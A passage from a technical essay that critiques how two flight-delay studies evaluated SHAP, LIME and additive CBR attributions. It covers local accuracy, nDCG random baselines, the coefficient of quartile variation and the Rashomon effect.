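Suppose the forecast is 25 minutes and the average is 10. Someone makes up +30 minutes for the day of the week and −20 for rain. If the incoming aircraft is then assigned the remaining 25 − 10 − 30 + 20 = 5 minutes, the explanation reproduces the forecast with zero error.

The same trick, adding the missing minutes to each flight's intercept, would cut LIME's average error from 8.62 to zero without changing any attribution or ranking. The error therefore can't measure how good the attributions are.

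Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) note in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that any explanation method can formally satisfy the sum condition through simple scaling, though the rescaled scores are unlikely to be the true contributions. Additive CBR satisfies the condition this way, using the multiplier $\gamma$.

Local accuracy, missingness and consistency, the three conditions in Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem, do not single out the Shapley values. Van Batenburg showed this with a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025). It reveals the features in one fixed order and credits each with the change it makes, without averaging over orders. The credits sum to the right total because the intermediate terms cancel. Missing features get zero by definition. Consistency holds because if a feature's contribution rises for every set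 of known features, it also rises for the set that precedes it in the fixed order.

Yet the result is unfair. Suppose the output is 0 with neither feature known, 1 with either one and 3 with both. The two features play identical roles, but the fixed order gives one of them 2 and the other 1, whereas SHAP gives each 1.5. The missing requirement is symmetry, under which features with identical roles must get identical attributions. Lundberg and Lee left it out because they thought it followed from consistency. Van Batenburg proves that Shapley values are the only solution when symmetry is added and both conditions are restricted to the features present in the input.

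He also found that the formula printed in Lundberg and Lee's theorem can violate local accuracy when a feature is missing from the input. In his example the attributions sum to 1 instead of 2. The usual Shapley formula, which averages over the features that are present, doesn't have this fault.

### What LIME's error means

LIME's 8.62 minutes does show that its numbers can't be read as shares of the forecast. A traveller who adds up the contributions will usually get a different delay from the one the airline announced, and the explanation leaves the difference unexplained. Lundberg and Lee trace the problem to LIME's heuristic choices of kernel, loss and penalty. Replacing them with the Shapley kernel, a squared loss and no penalty turns LIME into KernelSHAP.

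The error is a much weaker guide to whether LIME picked out the right features. In the two-feature example with equal weights, LIME fits 1.25 instead of 1.00, but it gives the two features about equal importance, as interventional SHAP does. Path-dependent SHAP sums exactly for the X2-first tree but gives X1 about twice the share of X2, so its proportions are further from interventional SHAP's than LIME's are.

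In this example, forcing LIME's line through the case removes the error there but increases the error for each of the other three combinations from 0.25 to 0.33. The constrained fit has an intercept of 2.36 and attributions of −0.67 and −0.70, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, tested whether methods that reproduce a model's prediction more accurately also give more accurate attributions. They used models whose true feature contributions they could calculate, and computed the rank correlation between the two kinds of accuracy. Across seven combinations of dataset and model, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 1.00. It was at least 0.8 in four of them and at most 0.41 in the other three.

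They conclude that an explainer that predicts accurately is not necessarily faithful, and vice versa. The correlations were all positive, though, so a good sum seems to be some evidence of good attributions, but not reliable evidence. The correlations are also rough, because only four methods have results for the recidivism and home-loan data, and swapping two neighbors in a ranking of four lowers the correlation from 1.0 to 0.8. None of the seven models was a tree ensemble.

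Ahmed and colleagues recommended further research on whether local accuracy indicates the quality of the attributions at all, and pointed out that this would first require a definition of feature attribution.

### Attributions in the unit of the forecast

Although local accuracy is weak evidence of faithfulness, Letzgus and colleagues give a reason to require it in regression. A classifier's output is often an abstract score, so people mostly use its attributions to rank features. A regressor predicts a quantity with a unit, such as euros, joules or minutes, and its attributions can be amounts that people use directly, for example to set a price. That only makes sense if the amounts add up to the prediction, as the conservation principle requires. Letzgus and colleagues therefore prefer methods that divide up the output, such as Shapley values, to sensitivity analysis, which measures how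 strongly the output responds to changes in each feature.

Ahmed and colleagues take the principle to mean that neither the model nor the explanation should normalize its values. This seems stricter than the original principle from Letzgus and colleagues, who standardized the features and rescaled the targets to between zero and one in their experiments. They noted that the model can be converted back to the original units before it is explained. LIME's contributions are in minutes even though its inputs are standardized, so it violates the principle only because the contributions don't add up to the right total.

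Conservation also doesn't determine the reference value from which attributions should be measured. Letzgus and colleagues illustrate this with an auction in which one bidder offers 1,100 and another 900, and the item sells for the higher bid. Measured from zero, the Shapley formula attributes 650 to the higher bidder and 450 to the lower bidder. But if the seller would not have sold for less than 1,000, only the extra 100 needs explaining, and all of it is attributed to the higher bidder. Both sets of attributions are in units of money, and both sum to the sale price minus the reference value.

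SHAP explains how a forecast differs from the average forecast, but a traveller with a tight connection might ask why the forecast is 25 minutes rather than 15. An analyst could answer this with interventional SHAP by using only background flights with forecasts of about 15 minutes. The attributions would then add up to the difference of about 10 minutes. Additive CBR always starts from zero minutes, so its baseline can't be changed in this way.

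### When the sums don't match

SHAP values sometimes don't add up to the number a user gets from the model, but the values are often still correct. According to SHAP's documentation, TreeExplainer explains the raw output of the trees, which for an XGBoost classifier is the log-odds, not the probability. The totals can also differ if the explanations and predictions are for different rows, or for the same rows in a different order.

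Regressors can have this problem too if they predict the logarithm of the target. Suppose the base value is 2.3 and two features get attributions of 0.7 and 0.2. These sum to 3.2, so the forecast is $e^{3.2}$, or 24.5 minutes. The sum is exact on the log scale, but the attributions are no longer in minutes. The attribution of 0.7 about doubles the forecast, which adds about 10 minutes if it is applied before the 0.2 and 12 if it is applied after. The *SHAP reference* for DataRobot, a commercial machine-learning platform, lists further steps that may come between the sum and the prediction, including offsets, exposure multipliers and caps.

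Other mismatches come from the software. *Explaining Tree Models with Interventional Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP*, a tutorial for the Python explanation library Alibi, computed interventional SHAP values for an XGBoost model on 2,560 rows. In 2,557 of them, the sum of the base value and the SHAP values differed from the model's output by 0.5, because the SHAP package had added the model's initial output to the base value. An error in the base value doesn't change the attributions. But in at least one row the difference was 0.84, which a constant offset can't explain.

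TreeExplainer checks the sums by default. According to SHAP's *Release notes*, version 0.47.1, from March 2025, fixed a tolerance that was too tight and an integer overflow, either of which could make the check fail. It also corrected SHAP values that really were wrong, for tree models with missing data under newer versions of scikit-learn. In May 2026, version 0.52.0 changed the GPU version of TreeExplainer so that missing values follow the same branches as in the original XGBoost model.

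The local accuracy check is useful for TreeExplainer because the package may run its own copy of the trees, which can differ from the original. KernelSHAP uses no such copy. It queries the original model and then forces its values to sum to the model's prediction. The flight-delay study used KernelSHAP, so its error of 3.3 millionths of a minute mainly confirms that the rows and units matched.

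## Feature rankings compared with the benchmark

Both flight-delay studies ranked the features of every test flight by their SHAP, LIME and additive CBR shares, and measured how well the SHAP and LIME rankings agreed with the benchmark's. They used normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure from web search that is higher when the most relevant pages appear near the top of the results. Here the features replace the pages, and the benchmark determines how relevant each feature is.

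### How nDCG scores a ranking

As Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013) define it in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, nDCG is a discounted sum of relevance divided by the largest sum any order could reach:

$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{M} y_{(r)}\,/\log_2(1+r)}{\sum_{r=1}^{M} y^{*}_{(r)}\,/\log_2(1+r)}$$

Here $y_{(r)}$ is the relevance of the feature in position $r$ of the explanation's ranking, and $y^{*}_{(r)}$ is the relevance of the feature that belongs there. The first position has a weight of 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.50 and the 42nd 0.18. A perfect ranking scores 1.

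In the invented flight from the CBR section, additive CBR gave 11.5 minutes to the incoming delay, 0.5 to the late departures and nothing to rain. If an explanation ranks rain first, the incoming delay second and the late departures third, the sum with the benchmark's minutes as relevance is 0 + 11.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 7.5. The best possible sum is 11.8, so the score is 0.64. An analyst could instead grade relevance by benchmark rank, giving the incoming delay 3 points, the late departures 2 and rain 1. The same explanation then scores 3.89 out of 4.76, or 0.82.

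The explanation's own shares affect the score only through their order. An explanation that gave the three features 5, 4 and 3 minutes would have a perfect nDCG, even though its share for the incoming delay would be 6.5 minutes too low.

### What a random order scores

Whether a score of 0.8 is good depends on what a random order would score. In a random order, the expected relevance at every position is the average relevance. The expected score is therefore the average relevance times the sum of the discounts, divided by the discounted sum of relevance for the best possible order. For 42 features, the discounts sum to 11.46.

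If the features get grades from 42 down to 1, the average grade is 21.5 and the best possible sum is 297, so a random order scores 0.83 on average. Other grading schemes give very different results.

| How relevance is graded | Average score of a random order |
|---|---|
| By rank, from 42 to 1 | 0.83 |
| Each feature has 80% of the relevance of the one above it | 0.51 |
| One feature has all the relevance | 0.27 |

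With grading by rank, even an exactly reversed order scores 0.66. The scores of random orders have a standard deviation of 0.039, so about two thirds of them fall between 0.79 and 0.87.

Wang and colleagues proved that with this discount, every ranking's score approaches 1 as the list grows, however bad the ranking is. The scores rise too slowly for this to explain why random orders of 42 features score so high, and with grading by rank, a random order of only ten features also averages 0.83. Wang and colleagues also proved that the better of two substantially different ranking methods still gets the higher nDCG if the list is long enough. This suggests that the difference between two scores is more informative than their level, although the theorem is about one growing list and the flight-delay studies averaged over many lists of 42.

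Neither study states how it graded relevance. Both used the Python library scikit-learn, whose function *ndcg_score* adds up whatever relevance numbers the user supplies. According to its documentation, negative relevance can push the result outside the range from 0 to 1. Additive CBR can produce negative shares, for example when an aircraft arrives early, so its raw shares would have been awkward to use as relevance. Other definitions of nDCG raise 2 to the power of the relevance, as Wang and colleagues mention. If relevance is graded by rank, this would lower the average score of a random order from 0.83 to 0.35.

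### The first study's scores

Ahmed and colleagues scored the rankings against two benchmarks. The first was additive CBR, which ranks the features separately for each flight. The second, included for reference, was the CBR model's list of 42 global weights, which come from XGBoost and are the same for every flight.

| | All 158,147 rows | 100,650 most accurate rows | 67,495 most accurate rows |
|---|---|---|---|
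| SHAP against additive CBR | 0.806 | 0.813 | 0.817 |
| LIME against additive CBR | 0.819 | 0.805 | 0.773 |
| SHAP against global weights | 0.74 | 0.722 | 0.717 |
| LIME against global weights | 0.882 | 0.847 | 0.800 |

Their tables give two figures for SHAP against the global weights on all rows, 0.74 and 0.806. The 0.806 is probably a copying error, because it is identical to SHAP's score against additive CBR and every other figure agrees between the tables. The 0.74 is also closer to SHAP's scores on the two subsets.

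The full table gives little support for Ahmed and colleagues' claim that SHAP is superior, which they base on the smallest subset, where SHAP scored 0.82 and LIME 0.77. SHAP led by only 0.008 on the middle set, and LIME scored higher on the set of all rows. Against the global weights, LIME led on every set by at least 0.08. In their conclusion, they write more cautiously that SHAP's lead in local accuracy did not carry over to the feature rankings.

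LIME's agreement with the global weights is unsurprising because its coefficients mostly reflect the ensemble's average behavior. Its rankings should therefore change less from flight to flight than SHAP's. A method that explained single flights well could easily score lower against one fixed ranking.

Ahmed and colleagues also noticed that SHAP's nDCG rose on the more accurate subsets as its local accuracy improved, and they call the two measures "somehow proportional". But SHAP's local accuracy error is only rounding, and it is hard to see how that could affect the order of the features. LIME's local accuracy also improved on the subsets, but its nDCG fell.

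If the study graded relevance by rank, a random order would score 0.83, and all six scores against additive CBR are below that. SHAP's 0.72 against the global weights would be even stranger, because it is about two thirds of the way from the score of a random order to that of an exactly reversed one. The weights and the SHAP values come from the same trees, so they should agree at least a little.

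One possible explanation is that Ahmed and colleagues used the weights and shares themselves as relevance scores. Random orders would then score much lower, and 0.72 or 0.81 could be fairly good. Another is that they sorted the SHAP values by sign as well as size. Suppose a flight's forecast delay is 3 minutes, compared with an average of 10, and the incoming aircraft's small delay gets the largest share, −5 minutes. Sorting from most positive to most negative would put this most important feature last. The published details don't show which explanation is right, so 0.806 could mean good agreement or none.

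Ahmed and colleagues instead suggest that SHAP did not score higher because it explains XGBoost, while the benchmark is a different model. They conclude that their results can't show that either method's attributions are valid.

### The 2025 study's rankings

Islam and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 36,000 synthetic test flights. Mean nDCG against additive CBR was 0.852 for SHAP (standard deviation 0.038) and 0.844 for LIME (0.039). SHAP's mean was higher in all six clusters, although the difference in cluster two was only 0.001. Islam and colleagues concluded that SHAP ranks the features better.

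The difference of 0.008 is probably real. The synthetic flights are altered copies of 1,800 real ones, but even if the test set contained only 1,800 independent flights, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.001. The difference is small, though, at about a fifth of the spread between individual flights.

Islam and colleagues probably graded relevance by rank, judging by the standard deviations. Grading by rank gives random orders a standard deviation of 0.039, and the reported values are between 0.037 and 0.040 for both methods in every cluster. If the study had used the shares themselves, the spread would depend on how concentrated the shares were, and such a close match would be a coincidence. If the grading was by rank, SHAP's average score is 13% of the way from a random order to a perfect one, and LIME's is 8%.

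Islam and colleagues also compared the methods' overall rankings of the 17 continuous features, and SHAP looks much better on this comparison. Both methods and the benchmark ranked feature 34 first. SHAP had the same top five features as the benchmark, in a different order, while LIME had three of the five. Two random sets of five features out of 17 would be identical about once in 6,000 tries, but would share at least three features 12% of the time. SHAP's agreement is therefore well beyond chance, but LIME's could be luck. Some agreement is expected because the benchmark takes its weights from the XGBoost model that SHAP explains.

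If the explanations were graded by rank, the scores for single flights are hard to reconcile with the overall rankings. An explanation that always put the benchmark's top feature first and shuffled the other 41 would average 0.88. One that had the right top five in any order and shuffled the rest would average 0.94. SHAP averaged only 0.852. Its rankings seem to match those of additive CBR overall, but much less for a particular flight, which is what a local explanation is meant to explain.

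SHAP's rise from 0.806 in the first study to 0.852 in the second is not evidence of progress, because the studies used different data and different SHAP algorithms. Ahmed and colleagues used KernelSHAP, while Islam and colleagues used TreeExplainer with its default settings.

### The coefficient of quartile variation

Islam and colleagues added a second measure, the coefficient of quartile variation (CQV), which they believe nobody had used to evaluate explanations before. It describes how spread out a set of numbers is relative to their size:

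$$\text{CQV} = \frac{Q_3 - Q_1}{Q_3 + Q_1}$$

$Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the incoming delays in a cluster have quartiles of 10 and 30 minutes, the CQV is 20/40 = 0.5. A few extreme flights barely affect the CQV because it uses quartiles.

For each feature in each cluster, Islam and colleagues plotted the CQV of the feature's values and the CQV of its attributions against each other. They reason that similar flights should have similar explanations, so the more a feature varies within a cluster, the more its attributions should vary. On this view, a good method's points lie near the diagonal, where the two CQVs are equal. Additive CBR's points were closest to the diagonal, with some outliers in clusters two, three and six. SHAP's were further away and LIME's further still.

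They stated a slightly different hypothesis, that SHAP's attributions would have smaller CQVs than LIME's. By their own reasoning, a smaller CQV is not always better, because an explanation can also vary too little.

Additive CBR has a built-in advantage on this measure. Its share for a feature is the feature's value times a fixed weight times the multiplier $\gamma$, and multiplying a set of numbers by a positive constant does not change its CQV. If $\gamma$ were the same for every flight in a cluster, every point would be exactly on the diagonal, even if the weights were random.

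It is also doubtful that a tree model's attributions should vary in the same way as feature values. Consider a model that adds 10 minutes to departures after 17:00 and uses no other feature. In a cluster of morning and early afternoon flights, the departure times might have quartiles of 10:30 and 13:30, which gives a CQV of 3/24 = 0.125. The model treats all these flights alike, so a correct explanation gives them the same attribution, with a CQV of 0, which puts the cluster's point off the diagonal. An ensemble has many more thresholds, so its output changes less abruptly, but that output need not rise in proportion to a feature's value as additive CBR's shares do.

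Attributions that change sign cause a worse problem. If 40% of the flights in the same model leave after 17:00, the average effect is 4 minutes, and SHAP gives −4 to the earlier flights and +6 to the later ones. These are also the quartiles, so the CQV is 10/2 = 5. If 60% leave after 17:00, the attributions are −6 and +4 and the CQV is −5. If half do, the attributions are −5 and +5, and the CQV is undefined because the denominator is zero. In all three cases, the attributions of early and late flights differ by 10 minutes.

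The CQV never exceeds 1 for numbers that aren't negative, and it can fall below zero when some of them are, though Islam and colleagues describe it as ranging from zero to infinity. SHAP values measure differences from an average, so many features will have positive values for some flights and negative values for others. Additive CBR's shares start from zero and are mostly positive. This difference could account for some of SHAP's distance from the diagonal even if its attributions were exactly right.

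The feature values have a similar problem, because the CQV depends on where a scale puts its zero. Temperatures with quartiles of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius have a CQV of 0.33, which drops to 0.017 when they are converted to kelvins.

Even for positive numbers, the CQV doesn't depend on which flight got which attribution. Shuffling a feature's attributions among the flights in a cluster would make most explanations wrong but leave the CQV unchanged. The CQV would also be the same if every attribution of that feature were ten times too large. At best, it shows whether the spread of a method's attributions is plausible.

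### More telling measures

A rank correlation would be easier to interpret than nDCG. Spearman's coefficient, which correlates two lists of ranks, averages 0 for random orders whatever the number of features. With 42 features, its standard deviation across random orders is 0.16, so a mean of 0.1 over thousands of flights would indicate weak but real agreement. Researchers who prefer nDCG could report it with the average score of shuffled rankings, graded the same way. They could also count only the first five positions, which scikit-learn supports. With grading by rank, this lowers the average score of a random order from 0.83 to 0.53.

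Shuffling the features is a weak test, though, because a method can pass it just by ranking features by their overall importance. A harder test would score the SHAP ranking for one flight against the benchmark's ranking for a different flight. If the score stays about the same, the agreement comes from global importance rather than anything specific to the flight.

Comparing rankings of all 42 features also gives a lot of weight to differences that don't matter. Swapping two neighboring features lowers Spearman's coefficient by the same amount whether their shares are 11 and 6 minutes or 0.2 and 0.1. Both studies used 1,000 samples. At that size, the standard error of each LIME coefficient is about 1.5 minutes by the earlier rough estimate, so LIME would rank features with small shares in nearly random order.

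Ties also complicate the comparison, because KernelSHAP's current default gives at least 32 of the 42 features a share of exactly zero. By default, scikit-learn scores tied features as if they were in random order. An explanation with the right ten features in the right order and 32 zeros would still score 0.97 with grading by rank, so giving most features no share barely lowers the score.

Top-k overlap is the number of features that two top-k lists share, so it avoids the noise at the bottom of the ranking. Two random sets of five out of 42 features share 0.6 features on average. The 2025 study reports the overlap only for its overall ranking. Computing it for each flight would show whether SHAP's overlap of five out of five also holds for individual explanations.

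For a regression, the most direct measure is the signed error in minutes, which is the method's share for a feature minus the benchmark's. It would be −6 if an explanation gave the incoming aircraft 6 minutes too few, an error that can't be measured from a ranking. Averaging the signed errors over many flights would also show whether a method consistently underrates a feature or errs in both directions.

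SHAP's and additive CBR's shares would have to start from the same base value before their sizes could be compared. If a flight's forecast delay is 25 minutes and the average is 10, SHAP's shares add up to 15 and additive CBR's to 25, so their totals differ by 10 minutes even if the methods agree about everything else. Subtracting each feature's average additive CBR share over the background flights would fix this, because the remaining shares would add up to the flight's CBR forecast minus the average one. It would also let the benchmark give negative shares to features that shorten the delay. The errors would still depend on additive CBR's units and weights, so they could be large because the benchmark is wrong.

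## Whether two accurate models should have the same attributions

Ahmed and colleagues checked the local accuracy of SHAP and LIME against XGBoost, but checked their attributions against the CBR model. The second comparison assumes that a good explanation of XGBoost should give the same attributions as a different model that does the same job well.

Whether two accurate models should have the same attributions depends on what the attributions are meant to describe. They could describe flights, for example by showing that a late incoming aircraft usually means a late departure, or they could describe the ensemble, by showing that XGBoost's forecast depends on the incoming aircraft. An accurate, transparent model is evidence about flights, but it is evidence about the ensemble only where the two models work alike. Suppose aircraft that arrive late also have little time to turn around, so either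 feature predicts the delay. If XGBoost mostly uses the turnaround time and the benchmark CBR model mostly uses the incoming delay, a faithful explanation of XGBoost should differ from the benchmark's attributions.

Researchers disagree about what "faithful" means. Sarpong and Commey use it for attributions that report what the model does. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) uses it for explanations that reflect the true relationship between the features and the outcome, so a perfect description of a mistaken model would count as unfaithful. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 studies that used SHAP or LIME, mainly in business research, and found that 42.5% treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data.

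### When the attributions have to match

Interventional SHAP runs a model on mixtures of the explained case and the background rows, and it uses only the outputs. Two models that give the same output for every possible input therefore have identical interventional SHAP values if the background data are the same, even if one is a CBR model and the other has 500 trees. Path-dependent SHAP can give such models different values, as it did for the X1-first and X2-first trees.

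Agreement on the test rows is a much weaker condition, because many of the mixtures are not in the test set. In the two-feature example, only 1% of the data have a positive X1 and a negative X2, and the tree outputs 2.03 for them. A second model could output 0 there and match the tree everywhere else. A random test set of 100 rows has a 37% chance of containing no such row, and the two models would then have the same test error. For a case with both features positive, both models output 2.00, but their interventional SHAP values are very different.

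| Output for a positive X1 and a negative X2 | SHAP value of X1 | SHAP value of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.03 (the tree) | 0.435 | −0.175 |
| 0 (the second model) | 0.100 | 0.180 |

The ranking reverses and X2's share changes sign, yet each explanation is correct for its own model. The 1% of the data has such a large effect because that combination has a weight of 34% in the mixtures when only X1 is known.

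Islam and colleagues called the XGBoost and CBR models in their 2025 flight-delay study functionally equivalent, but they compared the models' forecasts only on synthetic test flights. The two models' outputs could still be far apart for mixtures of two flights.

Ahmed and colleagues compared SHAP values for XGBoost with additive CBR, which changes the model and the attribution rule at the same time, so a low score could come from either. A cleaner comparison would run KernelSHAP on both models with the same background flights, which would take minutes. SHAP values add up across models, which is why TreeSHAP can handle one tree at a time. Subtracting the CBR model's SHAP values from XGBoost's therefore gives exactly the SHAP values of the difference between the two forecasts. This would show how much of each feature's share comes from the difference between the models.

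### The Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given type whose error is below some limit.

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) shows that models with similar accuracy can rank the same features differently. The paper uses data generated from a formula in which two correlated features, x1 and x2, play identical roles, a third has a smaller effect and a fourth has none. Five neural networks trained on these data had test errors between 0.47 and 0.62, compared with a standard deviation of 4.91 for the target. For an input where x1 and x2 had the same value, four of the networks gave x2 the larger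 SHAP value and one gave x1 the larger value. That network was the second most accurate of the five. Averaging the networks still gave x2 a clearly larger SHAP value than x1, 4.65 against 3.90, although the formula treats the two alike.

Laberge and colleagues propose reporting only the statements that hold for every good model. In this example, that leaves the statement that x1 and x2 each matter more than x3, a partial order in which some pairs of features have no ranking. They also tried this on house prices, with additive models whose error was within $200 of the best. The predictions for the cheapest house, which sold for about $52,000, still ranged from $40,000 to $83,000. In every model, the house's poor quality rating lowered the prediction, but the missing garage lowered it only in some. Models with similar average error can therefore differ widely on a single case, which is what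 local attributions explain.

Their method covers additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests. Boosted trees are harder because each tree depends on the ones before it, and this dependence also seems to make their attributions less stable. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes the mechanism. When two features carry nearly the same information, the first tree splits on one of them almost arbitrarily. The remaining errors then slightly favor that feature, so later trees tend to split on it again. Over thousands of trees, most of the credit goes to one feature.

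The experiments used interventional TreeSHAP, so the way the trees are arranged cannot explain the effect by itself. The stability score is 1 if repeated training always gives the same global ranking of features. On a breast cancer dataset, the usual practice of explaining the single best model scored 0.376, while averaging the SHAP values of up to 30 varied models scored 0.925. More trees did not help on synthetic data with correlations of 0.9, where one model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938 and the single best model scored 0.958.

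Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Retraining can produce two good models that rank a pair in opposite orders, and a faithful and complete ranking must change with them. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable attributions. Averaging over many models restores stability by reporting ties, but the result describes a group of models. A lender who must explain a decision made by one model still needs that model's own attributions, even if retraining would change them.

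The flight-delay model draws a random half of the flights and features for each tree, so a different random seed would produce a different ensemble. The benchmark would probably change too, since its weights come from XGBoost's importances.

How much the attributions of accurate models disagree varies a lot between datasets. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, compared 16 boosted models of California house prices, and pairs of them disagreed on the top SHAP feature in only about 10% of cases. Where the disagreement is large, requiring a smaller gap in accuracy may not reduce it much. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that changing the accuracy tolerance barely affected how well attributions agreed, particularly on image data.

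### Equal predictions from different kinds of model

The flight-delay benchmark compares a tree ensemble with a different kind of model, which could add further disagreement between their attributions. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured this effect for classifiers on 24 datasets. A hypothesis class is the set of functions that a type of model can represent. The study trained XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, random forests and logistic regression with default settings, and kept the test cases for which all five predicted the same class, 68.3% on average. For each of these cases, it compared the models' SHAP values in pairs using Spearman's rank correlation.

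In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the correlation was below 0.5.

| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two boosted tree models | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Boosted trees and a random forest | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Boosted trees and logistic regression | 0.41 to 0.43 |
| Random forest and logistic regression | 0.40 |

Tree and linear models disagreed the most, with 55.6% of their pairs below 0.5. By subtraction, about 22% of the pairs of tree models were also below 0.5. Of all pairs, 76.8% differed on at least one of the three most important features. On census data, XGBoost's income predictions were attributed mostly to marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were attributed to education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would flag only the logistic regression, even for people whom both models classified the same way.

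The study shows only a limited amount about regressors, partly because its models had to agree on the class but not on the score behind it. If one model gives a defendant a 51% risk of reoffending and another gives 95%, both predict "high risk", but their SHAP values must add up to different totals. Some of the reported disagreement therefore comes from models that were making quite different predictions. A test on a regression task such as predicting flight delays would need models whose forecasts agree to within a minute or so.

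The explanation methods also differed. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, but did not say which value function TreeSHAP used. If it ran without background data, the trees got path-dependent values and the linear model got interventional ones, which would widen the gap between their attributions.

Thackshanaramana regards a smaller experiment on 20 datasets as the central result. Every pair of XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000, while pairs of XGBoost and logistic regression models averaged 0.369. Thackshanaramana takes this as proof that randomness in training plays no part. But XGBoost's default settings use every row and every feature for every tree, so the seed has nothing to randomize, and the paired models were probably identical. The perfect agreement should disappear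 once trees draw random subsets, as in the flight-delay model. Neural networks also fit the theory poorly, because 34.4% of their pairs had correlations below 0.5, compared with 10.0% of pairs of tree models in the same experiment.

The study includes a theorem that the gap between the attributions of tree and linear models persists with unlimited data if the true relationship contains an interaction between features. The theorem applies less widely than it appears to. Its proof assumes that SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs and the feature distributions, which is false for path-dependent SHAP. The proof also uses class labels, whereas the experiments explain scores. If a tree model and a linear model gave equal outputs for every input, their interventional SHAP values would be equal, so no gap could persist.

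A simple threshold is a counterexample to the theorem's further claim that the gap vanishes if there are no interactions. Suppose flights after 17:00 leave 10 minutes later than the rest, whatever their other features. Trees can learn this step exactly and give a 16:55 departure a negative share. A linear model has to fit a slope, and may give the same flight a positive share because it leaves later in the day than average.

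The main finding is plausible despite these limits, and it fits the results on Rashomon sets. Even a perfect explanation of XGBoost could easily rank the features differently from a CBR model that makes similar forecasts, so a middling nDCG against the benchmark is weak evidence against SHAP.

### Does accuracy bring attributions closer to the truth?

The benchmark is easier to defend as a source of evidence about flights, since a model that predicts badly has probably not learned the right relationships. Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, offer some indirect evidence for this. They lowered the accuracy of classifiers on 25 real datasets by training them on less data, and retrained on 200 random resamples each time. As accuracy rose, the feature rankings became more stable and scored higher on "trueness", which measures how often a ranking has the most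 common top three features. This is only an upper bound on how often the ranking is true, and a method that always gave the same wrong ranking would get a perfect score.

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues could test the claim directly because they wrote the formulas that generated their 81 simulated datasets. They measured how often SHAP values moved in the right direction when a feature changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. This score was 0.104 higher for each five-percentage-point increase in a model's accuracy. But accuracy was not enough to ensure correct explanations. The ten best models for each dataset were within three percentage points of one another in accuracy, yet in one dataset the same feature ranked first for one of these models and 11th out of 20 for another. Correlation between features was the strongest predictor of misleading explanations.

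Li's simulation is an opposite case that also fits this pattern. Its credit scores are a linear function of four independent features, and five types of model all ranked the two most important features correctly. They disagreed only about the order of the other two, whose true importances were 24 and 25.

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues also found that when equally accurate models had similar SHAP rankings, those rankings tended to be close to the truth, with a correlation of 0.79 across datasets. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost useless as a signal, with a correlation of 0.09. If SHAP rankings for XGBoost matched those from several other accurate models of flight delays, that would be decent evidence about what drives delays. Additive CBR provides weaker evidence because it calculates shares by a different rule and takes its weights from the ensemble itself.

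### A benchmark fitted to the ensemble

A benchmark for faithfulness should reproduce the ensemble's predictions, including its mistakes. The flight-delay CBR model takes only its feature weights from XGBoost and bases its forecasts on the actual delays of past flights. On the same test flights, its average error is 5.82 minutes and XGBoost's is 9.22, so their forecasts must differ by at least 3.40 minutes on average. The CBR model's greater accuracy made it attractive as a benchmark, but it also makes the model a worse stand-in for XGBoost.

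Kenny and Keane's original twins were meant to produce the same results. Training the transparent model on the ensemble's outputs instead of the real outcomes is one way to get closer to that. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) tests this with additive "student" models that learn to reproduce a "teacher" model's outputs. On synthetic data with a known formula, the students' curves followed what the teacher had learned rather than the original data, and they matched the true curves when the teacher was accurate.

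With only a small change, the CBR model could serve as a copy of the XGBoost ensemble. Each stored flight would carry XGBoost's forecast instead of its actual delay, and the model would average those forecasts. Researchers could then measure how closely the copy matches the ensemble on new flights before using it to judge SHAP or LIME. They would also have to check it on mixtures of flights, because for an impossible flight a CBR model averages the nearest real ones, while the ensemble adds up the values of the leaves the flight falls into. The copy would still need an attribution rule that describes how it uses the features, which additive CBR does not provide.

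## Benchmarks whose true feature contributions are known

The flight-delay studies used a transparent model to judge explanations of a different model. In a stricter design, researchers run SHAP or LIME on the transparent model itself, such as a linear regression or a small decision tree, and compare the attributions with what that model does. This rules out disagreements that arise because two models use different features. The choice of reference can still cause disagreement, because even in a linear model several numbers could count as a feature's contribution.

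Ribeiro and colleagues used this design in the paper that introduced LIME. They trained classifiers to separate positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, using 1,600 training and 400 test reviews per dataset. The classifiers were sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, so the words behind each prediction were known. LIME listed up to ten words per review and recovered over 90% of the words the model had used, for both model types on both datasets.

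The test measured only recall, the share of the used words that appear in the explanation. If a prediction relied on four words, an explanation could list those four plus six irrelevant ones and still have a recall of 100%. It could also give every word the wrong sign or rank the most important word last without lowering its recall. The features were all binary, since a word is either in a review or not, so the test did not cover numeric features, whose bins cause much of LIME's trouble with trees.

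### Three references for a linear model

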